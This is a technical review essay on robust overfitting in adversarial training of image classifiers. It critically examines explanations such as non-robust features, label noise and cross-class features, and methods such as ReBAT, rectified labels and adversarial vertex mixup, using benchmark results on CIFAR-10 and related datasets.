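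So the network does learn to handle old attacks on its training images, but it may do this by memorising the photographs so firmly that perturbations designed for its old weights no longer work. It need not have learned anything about the patterns the attacker added.

Wang and colleagues therefore checked whether attacks during adversarial training really add non-robust features, using a version of the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. They attacked the network at epochs 60 and 1,000 and relabelled each misclassified image with the wrong class the network chose. Then they continued ordinary training on these images alone. Clean accuracy on the test set settled above 55%, whereas with random labels it fell to about 10%. They again used an attack budget of 16/255 because, by epoch 1,000, the network classified 94.7% of its training images correctly under the usual attack, leaving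 fewer than 2,700 errors to train on.

This is their only experiment that looks directly for naturally occurring non-robust features, and it has two weaknesses. The attack budget is twice the training budget, so some of the patterns the attack reversed may be robust at 8/255. More seriously, Wang and colleagues continued training the network they had just attacked, whereas Ilyas and colleagues trained a new one on the relabelled images, which is a cleaner test. The attacked network already gave each image its new label, so it could fit the data with little change and keep much of its earlier clean accuracy. Random labels would have forced it to change far more, so they are a poor control.

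In another experiment, they added non-robust features to the training images. They perturbed each image by up to 4/255 to lower the loss instead of raising it, which strengthens patterns that the network already associates with the correct class. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can reverse changes this small. Starting from the network at epoch 100, they trained for ten more epochs on the altered images, with random noise of the same size as a control. After a learning-rate cut, robustness on ordinary test images fell more when the added features were stronger. Without a cut, it fell much less. This is good evidence that a network can fit non-robust features after the cut and that doing so makes it less robust. But the added patterns agree with the labels, while the shortcut explanation concerns features of one class that the network learns to associate with another.

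### Looking for traces of the shortcut

If the shortcuts exist, a successful attack on a test image should no longer need many features of the wrong class. Wang and colleagues attacked test images using successively later versions of the network, then gave the successful attacks to the version from epoch 60. As overfitting progressed, the epoch-60 version assigned the attacked images to the same wrong class less often. This result is consistent with the shortcuts, but it would also occur if the two versions had become more different, since attacks tend to work best on the network they were made for.

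A second prediction is that if the network often mistakes training cats for dogs before the cut, it should learn dog features as cat features afterwards, and so mistake more test dogs for cats. Across pairs of classes A and B, the correlation between the rate of A-to-B training errors before the cut and the rise in B-to-A test errors grew steadily after the cut, but stayed near zero when there was no cut. The table of test errors by class also became much more symmetric, with A-to-B errors becoming about as common as B-to-A errors.

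However, the correlation adds little evidence beyond the symmetry. Before overfitting, the errors on training and test images followed nearly the same pattern. Suppose the network at first mistakes 30% of cats for dogs and 10% of dogs for cats in both sets, and both test rates then move to 20%. The dog-to-cat test rate has risen by 10 points and the cat-to-dog rate has fallen by 10. The larger initial training error therefore goes with the larger rise in the opposite test error, even if no shortcut exists. Anything that makes errors more symmetric, such as the loss of a bias towards certain classes, could produce both findings.

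Wang and colleagues also varied the budget of the training attack from 0 to 20/255. Overfitting increased up to about 10/255 and then decreased, although earlier work had suggested that stronger attacks always make it worse. On their account, weak attacks add few non-robust features to memorise, and very strong ones add more than the trainer can fit even after the cut. Any theory of this overfitting should explain the rise and fall, but the pattern is not specific evidence for non-robust features, because a network that cannot fit its perturbed training images has less opportunity to overfit them, whatever they contain.

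### What ReBAT achieves, and whether it uses soft labels

Their remedy, ReBalanced Adversarial Training (ReBAT), holds the trainer back. It divides the learning rate by only 1.5 at each cut instead of 10, and it keeps a second network whose weights are a moving average of the first one's past weights. It also adds a "bootstrapping" term to the loss:

$$L=-\ln p_y+\mu\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r).$$

Here $p$ is the current network's prediction on the perturbed image, $r$ is the averaged network's prediction on the same image, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the term.

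On CIFAR-10, ReBAT reached 51.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint and 51.2% at the end of training, while standard adversarial training fell from 47.5% to 42.3%. With a larger network (WideResNet-34-10), ReBAT stayed at 54.8% while the standard method fell from 51.9% to 45.9%. On CIFAR-100, ReBAT finished at 27.3% and the standard method at 19.8%.

The first term of the loss still uses a one-hot label, but the second acts as a soft target. For a fixed $r$, the total loss is lowest when the wrong classes keep the proportions they have in $r$, and the true class has the probability that solves

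$$\ln\frac{p_y}{1-p_y}-\ln\frac{r_y}{1-r_y}=\frac{1}{\mu\,p_y}.$$

If the averaged network gives the true class a probability of 0.7 and $\mu=1$, the loss is lowest when the trained network gives that class about 0.88. If $p$ and $r$ were swapped in the divergence, the loss would be equivalent to cross-entropy with a soft label that gives the true class 0.85. In both cases, the network no longer lowers its loss by pushing its confidence towards 1. Wang and colleagues describe the term as finer-grained supervision that helps to avoid overfitting to the labels.

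They also ran the method with the term switched off ($\mu=0$), which lets us separate the term's effect from that of the smaller cut. All the runs below use weight averaging.

| Learning rate divided by | Strength of the soft target (μ) | Best robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Final robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 50.8% | 50.6% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 51.1% | 51.2% |
| 4 | 0 | 50.4% | 47.0% |
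| 4 | 4 | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| 10 | 0 | 49.9% | 43.8% |
| 10 | 10, later 60 | 50.6% | 49.0% |

With a small cut, robust overfitting almost disappears without any soft target, and adding one improves the best result by only 0.3 points. With the usual tenfold cut, the soft target reduces the decline from 6.1 points to 1.6. Soft targets can therefore limit robust overfitting, but they are not necessary for limiting it.

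Strengthening the training attack after the learning-rate cut also reduces robust overfitting without soft labels. With weight averaging and a tenfold cut, raising the training budget to 12/255 reduced the decline in accuracy under AutoAttack to 3.3 points, and raising it to 16/255 reduced the decline to 1.1. However, clean accuracy at the best checkpoint fell from 83.5% to 69.5% when the budget rose from 8/255 to 16/255.

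ReBAT's success does not show that non-robust features were the problem. After 200 epochs, robust accuracy on the training images was about 65% with ReBAT, compared with over 80% with standard training. ReBAT therefore fit the training images less closely, which would be expected to help if the problem was too close a fit, whatever features were involved.

### Other explanations of the same overfitting

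Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, explain the timing without mentioning features. In their account, the learning-rate cut reduces the random fluctuations of the weights, which at first helps robustness. As training continues, the loss curves increasingly sharply around the current weights, so even small fluctuations raise it substantially. Their analysis gives only an upper limit on the loss under attack, but it accounts for both the early jump in robust accuracy and the later decline.

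*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes robust overfitting to excessive memorisation of one-hot labels. Wang and colleagues object that ordinary training uses the same labels and hardly overfits. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a 5% gap between training and test performance in ordinary training soon after a learning-rate cut. But such a gap can open without test accuracy falling, so it does not answer the objection.

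Two recent accounts still involve memorisation but explain overfitting differently. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) adds that the network forgets features shared between classes, and Lee and Chung attribute overfitting to noise memorised from images that the network cannot learn robustly. Both accounts are compatible with the ability of later networks to resist old attacks.

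### Are non-robust features real features?

Wang and colleagues accept Ilyas and colleagues' claim that non-robust features predict the label. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) had already raised the question of whether such features are "real" aspects of the world. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this experimentally in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They argued that a truly useful feature should help under several ways of learning, not only when a network learns from labels.

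Li and colleagues built one version of CIFAR-10 with only non-robust features and another with only robust ones. They trained networks on each in four ways: with labels, by matching altered copies of the same image, by filling in missing patches, and by removing noise. They then measured how accurately a linear classifier could use what each network had learned, as a fraction of the accuracy with natural images. In the worst case, this fraction was 0.791 for robust features and only 0.307 for non-robust features. For learning with labels alone, the figures from Ilyas and colleagues were 0.854 and 0.823. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. Attacks likewise transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between ways of learning.

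Wang and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with Li and colleagues' paper, replied that their explanation requires only that non-robust features be useful for classification. The reply is sound because the adversarial training they study uses labels, and a pattern that sways a classifier can do harm there even if a network trained to fill in missing patches would ignore it.

Later work supports this narrower kind of usefulness. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the relabelling experiment with new networks on five collections of medical images. Every network beat chance on the original test images. On PathMNIST, for example, balanced accuracy (the average over classes) was 59.2%, compared with 11% for guessing. On images distorted by blur, noise or other effects, most networks did only slightly better than chance.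 Because the target classes were random, part of the accuracy may come from robust cues like those Goh found in the original experiment.

A feature that helps on average can still mislead on particular images. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, found that a standard ResNet-50 misclassified 4.3% of ImageNet validation images that an adversarially trained one got right. Removing fine detail corrected the standard network on 31.8% of these. But when they transplanted the fine detail into other photographs, the network gave those photographs the same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. The effect of these natural patterns, at least, depends heavily on the rest of the image, unlike that of the texture in the cat-and-dog story.

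Li and colleagues also disputed Ilyas and colleagues' finding that ordinary training on images with only robust features produces a robust classifier. One such classifier kept just 12.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, and they inferred that robust features are not enough for robustness. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found a similar weakness but explained it differently. They compared each attacked network with four others trained in the same way from different random starting points. A perturbation that also changes the average prediction of the other four has probably altered a feature of the data; otherwise, it exploits a quirk of the one network, which they call a bug. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 on the classifier trained on "robust" images altered features of the data, so Crawford and colleagues inferred that those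 images still contained non-robust features and that the classifier had learned them.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they represent more features than they have dimensions, which makes the features overlap and interfere with each other. In toy models, changing this overlap changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the overlap. In a ResNet-18, they tested only the effect of adversarial training on the overlap, so whether the overlap causes the vulnerability there remains open.

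Crawford and colleagues also measured adversarially trained networks. At 8/255, about 37% of the successful attacks on one such network hardly affected the other four, compared with 0.2% for a standard network. Altering features of the data took an average perturbation of about 13/255 in the adversarially trained network and about 3/255 in the standard one. Many of the attacks that still succeed at the usual budget therefore seem to exploit quirks of one network rather than non-robust features that several networks share. Crawford and colleagues did not compare networks before and after a learning-rate cut, so it remains unknown which kind of attack accounts for robust overfitting. Their method would also need a change to answer that question, because all five networks learn from the same photographs and a pattern they all memorised would count as a feature of the data.

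## Why would a softer label prevent the overfitting?

ReBAT's soft target reduced robust overfitting after a large cut in the learning rate, but that result does not explain why softness should help. Researchers have given three reasons: soft labels keep training from discarding weak features, one-hot labels are wrong for perturbed images, and one-hot labels discourage features that several classes share. The last two have some experimental support, but none of the three explains how a soft label would stop a network from relying on non-robust features.

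### Keeping weak features in use

Lee and colleagues, who named adversarial feature overfitting, argue briefly that label smoothing can regularise it directly and that soft labels can keep the weights on the ordinary weak features from becoming zero. Their theorems are about the variance of the classifier's output and don't mention labels, so they don't connect soft labels to adversarial feature overfitting.

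Their own Gaussian model does not explain why a softer label would prevent the overfitting. With two classes, the smoothed loss is a convex function of the margin $g$, the score for the true class after the attack, and is lowest at $g=\ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$, or about 2.2 for $\lambda=0.9$. If the weights can take any size, we can move the weight that a classifier gives to the ordinary weak features onto the features that look robust in the sample, in the amount that keeps the average margin before the attack unchanged. These features have a higher mean, so they need less weight. The attack then does less harm, because its effect is proportional to the total weight. The margin also loses the noise of the weak features, and because the loss is convex, less noise around the same average means a lower average loss.

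If we neglect the small noise $\sigma_A$, as Lee and colleagues do, the training loss is still lowest with zero weight on the ordinary weak features for every value of $\lambda$. A soft label can therefore at most change how quickly training reaches zero weight. Stopping training earlier would not help if an attacker can reverse those features, because any weight on them then lowers robust accuracy.

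The look-alikes cause the overfitting in this model, and smoothing cannot remove them either. In the training sample they have the same distribution as the robust feature, so changing the labels uniformly affects the look-alikes and the robust feature equally. Smoothing limits the size of the weights, but robust accuracy depends only on their relative sizes. In the earlier worked example with three look-alikes, robust accuracy on new data is 61% with one-hot labels and stays at 61% for any $\lambda$ above one half.

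Softer labels could make a difference if the misleading features occurred only in certain images and those images received the softer labels. The later paper by Lee and colleagues (2026) assumes this and proves that the amount of smoothing should depend on how difficult an image is. Lee and Chung similarly prove that their network avoids memorising noise if the images it cannot learn robustly have labels that give both classes equal probability. Using $\lambda=0.9$ for every image would still require a margin of 2.2 on those images. The network could reach that margin only by memorising something, though less than it would with one-hot labels.

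### Wrong labels for perturbed images

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, focus on the labels instead of the features. Adversarial training perturbs an image but keeps its original label. If the perturbation makes a cat look slightly more like a dog, the label "cat" with probability 1 is no longer quite right. Dong and colleagues call this mismatch label noise and argue that the network overfits because it eventually fits the noise.

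They measure the mismatch by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. In the first of two steps in their derivation, they show that an attack must change the true label distribution by some minimum amount. The attack moves the image in the direction in which the probability of the true class falls fastest, so the change is roughly $\varepsilon$ times the steepness of that probability, minus a correction for curvature. The probability is flat where it reaches 1, so an image on which it is well below 1 must lie some distance away, on a slope.

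Second, if the labels in a training set follow one distribution and the true labels another, the share of wrong labels is at least the average distance between the two, apart from sampling error. Together these steps give Theorem 4.3:

$$p_e\;\ge\;\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L}\;-\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M\;-\;s_N .$$

Here $p_e$ is the share of wrong labels among the perturbed images, and $q$ is the average probability of the true class on the clean ones. $L$ limits how fast the true-class probability can change, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are its smallest and largest curvatures. The sampling term $s_N$ is only about 0.006 for 50,000 images at 95% confidence.

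A simpler example shows why slight distortions could matter. Suppose many copies of one image all carry the correct label, and a perturbation then moves 0.1 of the probability from the true class to the other classes. At least about 10% of the labels are now wrong. A label with a true-class weight of 0.9 would match the new distribution exactly, so plain label smoothing is the right correction in this special case.

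The general bound is much weaker than the example suggests. If the clean images are unambiguous, $q=1$ and the first term is zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any noise. The theorem also requires $\sigma_m$ to be positive, meaning that the probability curves upward in every direction. But the proof compares each image with a point where the probability peaks, and there it must curve downward. Even if $\sigma_m$ measures only the size of the curvature, it is probably close to zero for images, since many directions in pixel space hardly affect the class.

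The "true" label distribution of a perturbed cat image is also unclear. People still see a cat, so the distribution can't come from what they see. It could be the probability of each class given the image's features. If a faint texture predicts dogs, an image with that texture is more likely to show a dog. But natural photographs almost never combine a clear cat with strong dog texture, so the data hardly determine this probability.

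Dong and colleagues argue that an adversarially trained network's predictions approximate the true distribution, and they bound the error. One term of the bound grows with the number of balls of radius at least $\varepsilon$ needed to cover the training images. Two different photographs almost always differ by far more than 8/255 in some pixel value, so at that radius each image needs its own ball. For ten classes and 95% confidence, the term is then at least 4.3, but the error is measured in total variation distance, which never exceeds 1. Larger balls reduce this term but increase another.

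### Tests of the label-noise account

The experiments are more persuasive than the bound. In one, Dong and colleagues attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then trained a new network on the fixed images in the ordinary way. The new network clearly overfitted with perturbations of 16/255, but not on the unperturbed images. Gaussian noise caused no overfitting either, even at 80/255, which raised the test error to a comparable level. So overfitting does not require an attacker that keeps adapting to the network. But adversarial perturbations, unlike Gaussian noise, can also add patterns of a wrong class, which the network may memorise. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether wrong labels or misleading features caused the overfitting.

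Two other findings fit the theorem. Robust overfitting disappeared when the training budget was small, and also when Dong and colleagues trained only on the images that an ensemble of networks classified most confidently.

They also looked for double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again. In ordinary training, researchers had seen this pattern over the course of a run mostly when many labels were wrong. Adversarial training of a large network (WRN-28-5) produced the same pattern, with robust test error falling again after about 1,000 epochs. These runs used a fixed learning rate and no weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, so overfitting doesn't always require the learning-rate cut that triggered it in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

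*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) provides independent evidence that fitting wrong labels harms robustness. As the share of randomly assigned labels grew, networks that fitted them became more vulnerable to PGD, while their ordinary test error rose much more slowly. This would explain why clean accuracy can hold up during robust overfitting. Wang and colleagues object that ordinary training also uses one-hot labels but hardly overfits. The wrong-label explanation helps answer this objection, because it holds that the labels become wrong only when the images are perturbed.

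### Rectified labels

To correct the labels, Dong and colleagues first train a network adversarially in the usual way. They then train a second network of the same design on labels that combine the first network's prediction with the original label:

$$q=\omega\,\mathrm{softmax}(z/T)+(1-\omega)\,e_y .$$

The vector $z$ contains the first network's logits on the perturbed image, $e_y$ is the one-hot label, and $\omega$ is the prediction's weight in the soft label. A temperature $T$ above 1 flattens the prediction. If $\omega=0.8$ and the flattened prediction gives the true class a probability of 0.6, the soft label gives it $0.8\times0.6+0.2=0.68$. The other classes share the remaining 0.32 in the same proportions as in the flattened prediction.

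Theorems 5.1 and 5.2 state that some temperature $T$, and some value of $\omega$, bring the label at least as close to the true distribution as it was without the adjustment. Both are trivial as stated, since $T=1$ and $\omega=1$ leave the label unchanged. The proof of Theorem 5.1 contains the more useful result that, if the network correctly predicts a perturbed image's most probable true class, a suitable temperature makes the network's prediction at least as accurate as the one-hot label.

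In practice, the method has to use one temperature and one $\omega$ for all images. Dong and colleagues choose the pair that gives the lowest loss on perturbed validation images with known classes. To check that a single pair is reasonable, they blended each training image with one from another class, so that they knew the correct proportion of each class. The best temperature for most correctly classified images was between 0.5 and 1.5, and the best $\omega$ for most misclassified ones was between 0.5 and 0.7. On ordinary CIFAR-10, minimizing the validation loss gave $T=1.47$ and $\omega=0.8$.

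The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a PreActResNet-18, first at the best checkpoint and then at the end of training. The fixed soft labels use settings from earlier work, $T=2$ and $\omega=0.5$.

| Data set | One-hot labels | Fixed soft labels | Rectified labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.4%, then 41.4% | 48.8%, then 46.3% | 49.1%, then 48.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.8%, then 19.8% | 25.8%, then 23.6% | 26.4%, then 26.2% |
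| Tiny ImageNet | 17.2%, then 15.4% | 17.9%, then 17.2% | 18.3%, then 18.4% |

Rectified labels thus nearly eliminate the decline and also improve on the best checkpoint with one-hot labels by 1.1 to 1.7 points. Misleading gradients do not explain the gain on CIFAR-10, because it also appears under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Under that attack, accuracy stayed at 55.2% with rectified labels but fell from 53.5% to 48.9% with one-hot labels.

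In a grid search on CIFAR-10, the settings with the lowest validation loss also reduced overfitting the most, as the label-noise account predicts. But besides correcting errors, rectified labels limit the confidence that training rewards and give the second network information about which classes resemble each other. Any of these three effects could produce the improvement. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a single temperature and $\omega$ improve the labels only on average, not image by image, and that the method requires training an extra network.

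### Features that several classes share

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, by Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), attributes robust overfitting to the network abandoning useful cross-class features, which are features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help distinguish a car from a bird, but they also raise the "truck" logit on a photograph of a car. Early in adversarial training the loss is high, and wheels help reduce it. Later, with a one-hot label, the network can reduce the loss further by ignoring wheels and relying on features that only cars have. If a soft label gave "truck" some probability, ignoring wheels would reduce the loss less.

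Wei and colleagues measure the network's use of shared features at its last layer, where each logit is a sum of weighted feature values. For each class, they list the terms that add up to its logit and average these lists over attacked test images of that class. They compute the cosine similarity of every pair of averaged lists and add up the positive values. With ten classes there are 90 ordered pairs, so the total, which they call class attribution similarity, cannot exceed 90.

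For a PreActResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, total similarity fell from 25.6 at the best checkpoint to 9.0 at the end of training, or from an average of about 0.28 to 0.10. Robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5% over the same period. Similarity also fell on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, in training with an $L_2$ budget, and in a vision transformer. It hardly changed with a budget of only 2/255, where there is little overfitting. Distillation also kept the final similarity close to its value at the best checkpoint.

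Heat maps show which regions of an image influenced the network. On one attacked photograph, the best checkpoint responded to the whole car, including a wheel, and classified it correctly. The final network responded only to the roof and misclassified the car. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that not every image has features this easy to interpret.

This evidence is correlational. A network that separates its training classes more sharply will tend to use less similar features for them, so the fall in similarity may be a by-product of overfitting rather than its cause. Similarity alone is also a poor predictor of robustness. After ten epochs, similarity was 16.7, almost twice its final value, but robust accuracy was only 36.9%. A direct test would force a network to keep its shared features late in training and check whether it still overfitted.

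### The three-class model

Wei and colleagues support their explanation with a three-class model. Each class has one exclusive feature, and each pair of classes shares one. A feature follows $\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2)$ in the classes that have it and is zero in the others. The classifier gives nonnegative weights $w_1$ to the exclusive features and $w_2$ to the shared ones. Training minimises the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit under the worst attack, plus a penalty $\frac{\tau}{2}(w_1^2+w_2^2)$.

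An example from class 1 shares one feature with class 2 and another with class 3. Whichever of these is larger supports the stronger rival as much as it supports class 1, so only the smaller one helps. The smaller of two such independent values averages $\mu-\sigma/\sqrt\pi$. The attack subtracts $2\varepsilon$, so the best weights are

$$w_1=\frac{\mu-2\varepsilon}{\tau},\qquad w_2=\frac{\max\big(\mu-2\varepsilon-\sigma/\sqrt\pi,\;0\big)}{\tau}.$$

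It follows (Theorem 1) that training keeps the exclusive features for any budget below $\mu/2$ but drops the shared ones once the budget exceeds $\varepsilon_0=\frac12(\mu-\sigma/\sqrt\pi)$. The shared features are still helpful because, by Theorem 2, increasing $w_2$ from zero to $w_1$ makes the true class more likely to outscore any given wrong class under attack.

But a classifier has to beat both rivals at once, and the proof of Theorem 2 covers only one. With $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the threshold $\varepsilon_0$ is about 0.36. The following probabilities, calculated from the model with these values, show the difference.

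| Budget | Weight on shared features | True class beats one given rival | True class beats both rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | 95% | 95% |
| 0.1 | same as on exclusive features | 99% | 98% |
| 0.4 | none | 66% | 66% |
| 0.4 | same as on exclusive features | 71% | 57% |

Training keeps the shared features at a budget of 0.1, where they improve robust accuracy, and drops them at 0.4, where they reduce it. In general, training drops them at the same budget at which they stop helping, because a small weight on them raises the chance of beating both rivals exactly when $\mu-2\varepsilon>\sigma/\sqrt\pi$, which is also the condition for $w_2>0$. So in this model, one-hot training does not discard shared features that would have made the classifier more robust.

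Theorem 3 and Corollary 1 add label smoothing, with a share $\beta$ of the loss on the wrong classes. Smoothing raises the threshold to

$$\varepsilon_1=\frac12\left(\frac{\mu}{1-\beta}-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}\right)$$

and, for any budget below it, makes $w_2$ larger than one-hot training would. This follows almost directly from the loss that Wei and colleagues chose, which rewards higher logits for the wrong classes, and shared features raise those logits. Keeping the features is not always an advantage, either. In the example with a budget of 0.4, smoothing with $\beta=0.1$ keeps a small weight on them and lowers robust accuracy by almost a point.

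The model also leaves out non-robust features and finite training samples. It can describe which features the best classifier uses at a given budget, but it can't describe a classifier that does well on its training images and badly on new ones.

The theorems are about label smoothing, but the experiments with soft labels use distillation. Wei and colleagues treat the two as equivalent because the three classes in the theorems are symmetrical. The classes in CIFAR-10 are not symmetrical, since cars have more in common with trucks than with birds. For a photograph of a car, a smoothed label gives "truck" and "bird" the same probability, so the loss is lowest when their logits are equal. The loss is therefore not at its lowest if wheels raise the "truck" logit above the "bird" logit. Distillation can give "truck" a higher probability than "bird", so it fits the proposed mechanism better.

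### Where the explanations agree and conflict

The label-noise and memorisation explanations are compatible. If a perturbed image of a cat contains patterns of a dog, a network may be able to fit the label "cat" only by memorising details of that image, and those details may be non-robust features. Lee and colleagues want the network to keep using weak features, which raises robust accuracy only if those features survive an attack. The cross-class account could also repair this part of their argument, because features shared between classes, such as wheels, might survive.

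The accounts differ on which images need softer labels. The label-noise account softens each label according to how ambiguous the perturbed image is, while Lee and Chung want uncertainty only on images that the network cannot learn robustly. In their 2026 paper, Lee and colleagues gave random labels to the 5,000 easiest images in CIFAR-10, and robust accuracy kept declining during training. Random labels on the 5,000 hardest images made little difference. If the damage depended only on the number of wrong labels, both changes should have hurt about equally. The result fits the label-noise account only if the original labels of hard images are already almost as difficult to learn from as random ones.

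The explanations also lead to different predictions for large perturbation budgets in training. Stronger perturbations should distort the true labels more, so label noise alone gives no reason for overfitting to decrease as the budget grows. Wei and colleagues found that the drop in robust accuracy from the best checkpoint to the last did decrease, from 5.3 points at a budget of 8/255 to 4.6 at 12/255 and 3.2 at 16/255. Over the same budgets, the drop in attribution similarity shrank from 16.6 to 10.2 and then 9.1. Their explanation is that a network trained against strong attacks learns fewer shared features and so has fewer to lose. But the network may simply fit its training images less closely, as may also be the case in Wang and colleagues' similar experiment.

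The three explanations differ most in how a soft label should divide probability among the wrong classes. If soft labels work by preserving shared features, "truck" should get more probability than "bird" on a photograph of a car. If they work by correcting label noise, the class towards which the perturbation moved the image should get more, though this will often be "truck" too. If they work only by limiting confidence, the division should hardly matter. One test is to shuffle the wrong-class probabilities within each label while keeping the true-class probability fixed. This should remove much of the benefit if either of the first two explanations is right, but little if the third is.

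## How does adversarial vertex mixup work, and what did it achieve?

Lee and colleagues proposed adversarial vertex mixup (AVmixup) to counter adversarial feature overfitting. The method moves each training image a random distance in the direction of an attack and softens the label more as the distance grows. In their experiments, it raised accuracy under PGD by up to 13 points and also raised clean accuracy. Much of the gain in robustness disappeared when the attack used the CW loss, and on CIFAR-100 plain label smoothing did better than AVmixup against that attack.

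### The algorithm

For each small batch of images, the trainer first runs PGD against the current network, which gives a perturbation $\delta$ for every image $x$. This is the same attack as in ordinary adversarial training, with 10 steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. The trainer then extends the perturbation by a scaling factor $\gamma\ge1$. The point it reaches is the adversarial vertex:

$$x_{av}=x+\gamma\,\delta .$$

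Next, it draws a number $\alpha$ uniformly between 0 and 1 for each image and takes the corresponding point on the line between the image and the vertex:

$$\hat x=\alpha x+(1-\alpha)x_{av}=x+(1-\alpha)\gamma\,\delta .$$

The label follows the same proportions. The image itself has a smoothed label with true-class weight $\lambda_1$, the vertex has one with true-class weight $\lambda_2$, and the point between them gets a blend in which the true class has the weight

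$$\lambda=\alpha\lambda_1+(1-\alpha)\lambda_2 .$$

Finally, the trainer updates the network on $\hat x$ with this label, using the usual cross-entropy loss. This adds a few lines of code to ordinary adversarial training and hardly any computation.

AVmixup is named after mixup, but it blends an image with a distorted version of itself instead of with a different image. Bunk, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2021) criticised it in *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification* for not using the space between different images.

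In their main experiments, Lee and colleagues set $\gamma=2$, $\lambda_1=1.0$ and $\lambda_2=0.1$. Suppose there are ten classes and PGD has raised one pixel value from 100 to 108, the most the budget allows. The vertex then has the value 116, and the possible training points lie between 100 and 116. The last column of the table gives the loss-minimizing gap between the true class's logit and each of the others, calculated with the formula for label smoothing.

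| α | Pixel value | Weight of the true class | Weight of each other class | Best logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the image) | 100 | 1 | 0 | no finite value |
| 0.75 | 104 | 0.775 | 0.025 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 (the ordinary adversarial example) | 108 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 2.4 |
| 0.25 | 112 | 0.325 | 0.075 | 1.5 |
| 0 (the vertex) | 116 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The label is uniform at the vertex, but at the ordinary adversarial example the true class still has 11 times the weight of any other. A network that matched these labels exactly would therefore classify that example correctly, with 55% confidence. Half of all draws land beyond the ordinary adversarial example, where this pixel has changed by more than the budget. A quarter land less than halfway from the clean image to that example, so the network also trains on many nearly clean images with nearly one-hot labels, which ordinary adversarial training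 does not use.

The same settings soften the labels less when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100, a true-class weight of 0.1 leaves about 0.009 for each of the other 99 classes, so the true class is 11 times as probable as any other at the vertex. The best logit gap at the vertex is then 2.4, the same as at the ordinary adversarial example with ten classes.

Adversarial vertex mixup softens the label in proportion to the size of the perturbation, which fits Dong and colleagues' label-noise account. It fits Lee and colleagues' theory less well, because it softens the labels of all images over the same range, and this does not remove the look-alike features in their Gaussian model.

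### Results under PGD and CW

For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Lee and colleagues trained a large network (WRN-34-10) for 80,000 steps and divided the learning rate by 10 halfway through and again at three quarters. They compared AVmixup with ordinary adversarial training on one-hot labels and on smoothed labels. The attacks had a budget of 8/255. PGD-20 is PGD with 20 steps, and CW-20 takes 20 steps on the CW loss.

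| Data set | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) | Robust accuracy (CW-20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One-hot labels | 86.88% | 46.34% | 47.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | Label smoothing, λ = 0.9 | 87.64% | 50.29% | 50.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | Label smoothing, λ = 0.8 | 87.28% | 50.87% | 50.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | AVmixup | 93.24% | 58.23% | 53.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | One-hot labels | 61.29% | 25.17% | 22.98% |
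| CIFAR-100 | Label smoothing, λ = 0.9 | 61.77% | 27.13% | 25.34% |
| CIFAR-100 | Label smoothing, λ = 0.8 | 62.10% | 28.81% | 26.15% |
| CIFAR-100 | AVmixup | 74.81% | 38.49% | 23.46% |

On CIFAR-10, AVmixup gained 11.9 points over one-hot labels under PGD-20 but only 6.3 under CW-20. On CIFAR-100, it gained 13.3 points under PGD-20 but only half a point under CW-20, whereas plain smoothing with $\lambda=0.8$ gained more than 3 points under each attack. A network's true robust accuracy is closer to the lower of its accuracies under the two attacks. Measured by that lower accuracy, AVmixup is 3 points better than smoothing on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 points worse on CIFAR-100.

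The gain in clean accuracy does not depend on the attack. The CIFAR-10 network reached 93.24% clean accuracy, within 2.3 points of a network trained without any attack (95.48%), which had no robust accuracy under PGD or CW.

AVmixup also seems to prevent robust overfitting, at least when robustness is measured with PGD. With one-hot labels, accuracy under 10-step PGD began to fall after about 40,000 steps, when the learning rate was first cut, while with AVmixup it kept rising. The size of the improvement is therefore hard to judge, because the one-hot baseline had probably overfitted by the time its reported accuracy was measured. AVmixup's 58.23% is only half a percentage point above what Rice and colleagues reached under 20-step PGD with plain PGD training and early stopping, though the training settings differ, so the comparison is rough.

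Lee and colleagues also built AVmixup into the original TRADES code. There, AVmixup reached 58.27% accuracy under PGD-20 and 90.36% clean accuracy, compared with 56.61% and 84.92% for TRADES, which needs about twice as much GPU memory. They report no CW result for this comparison.

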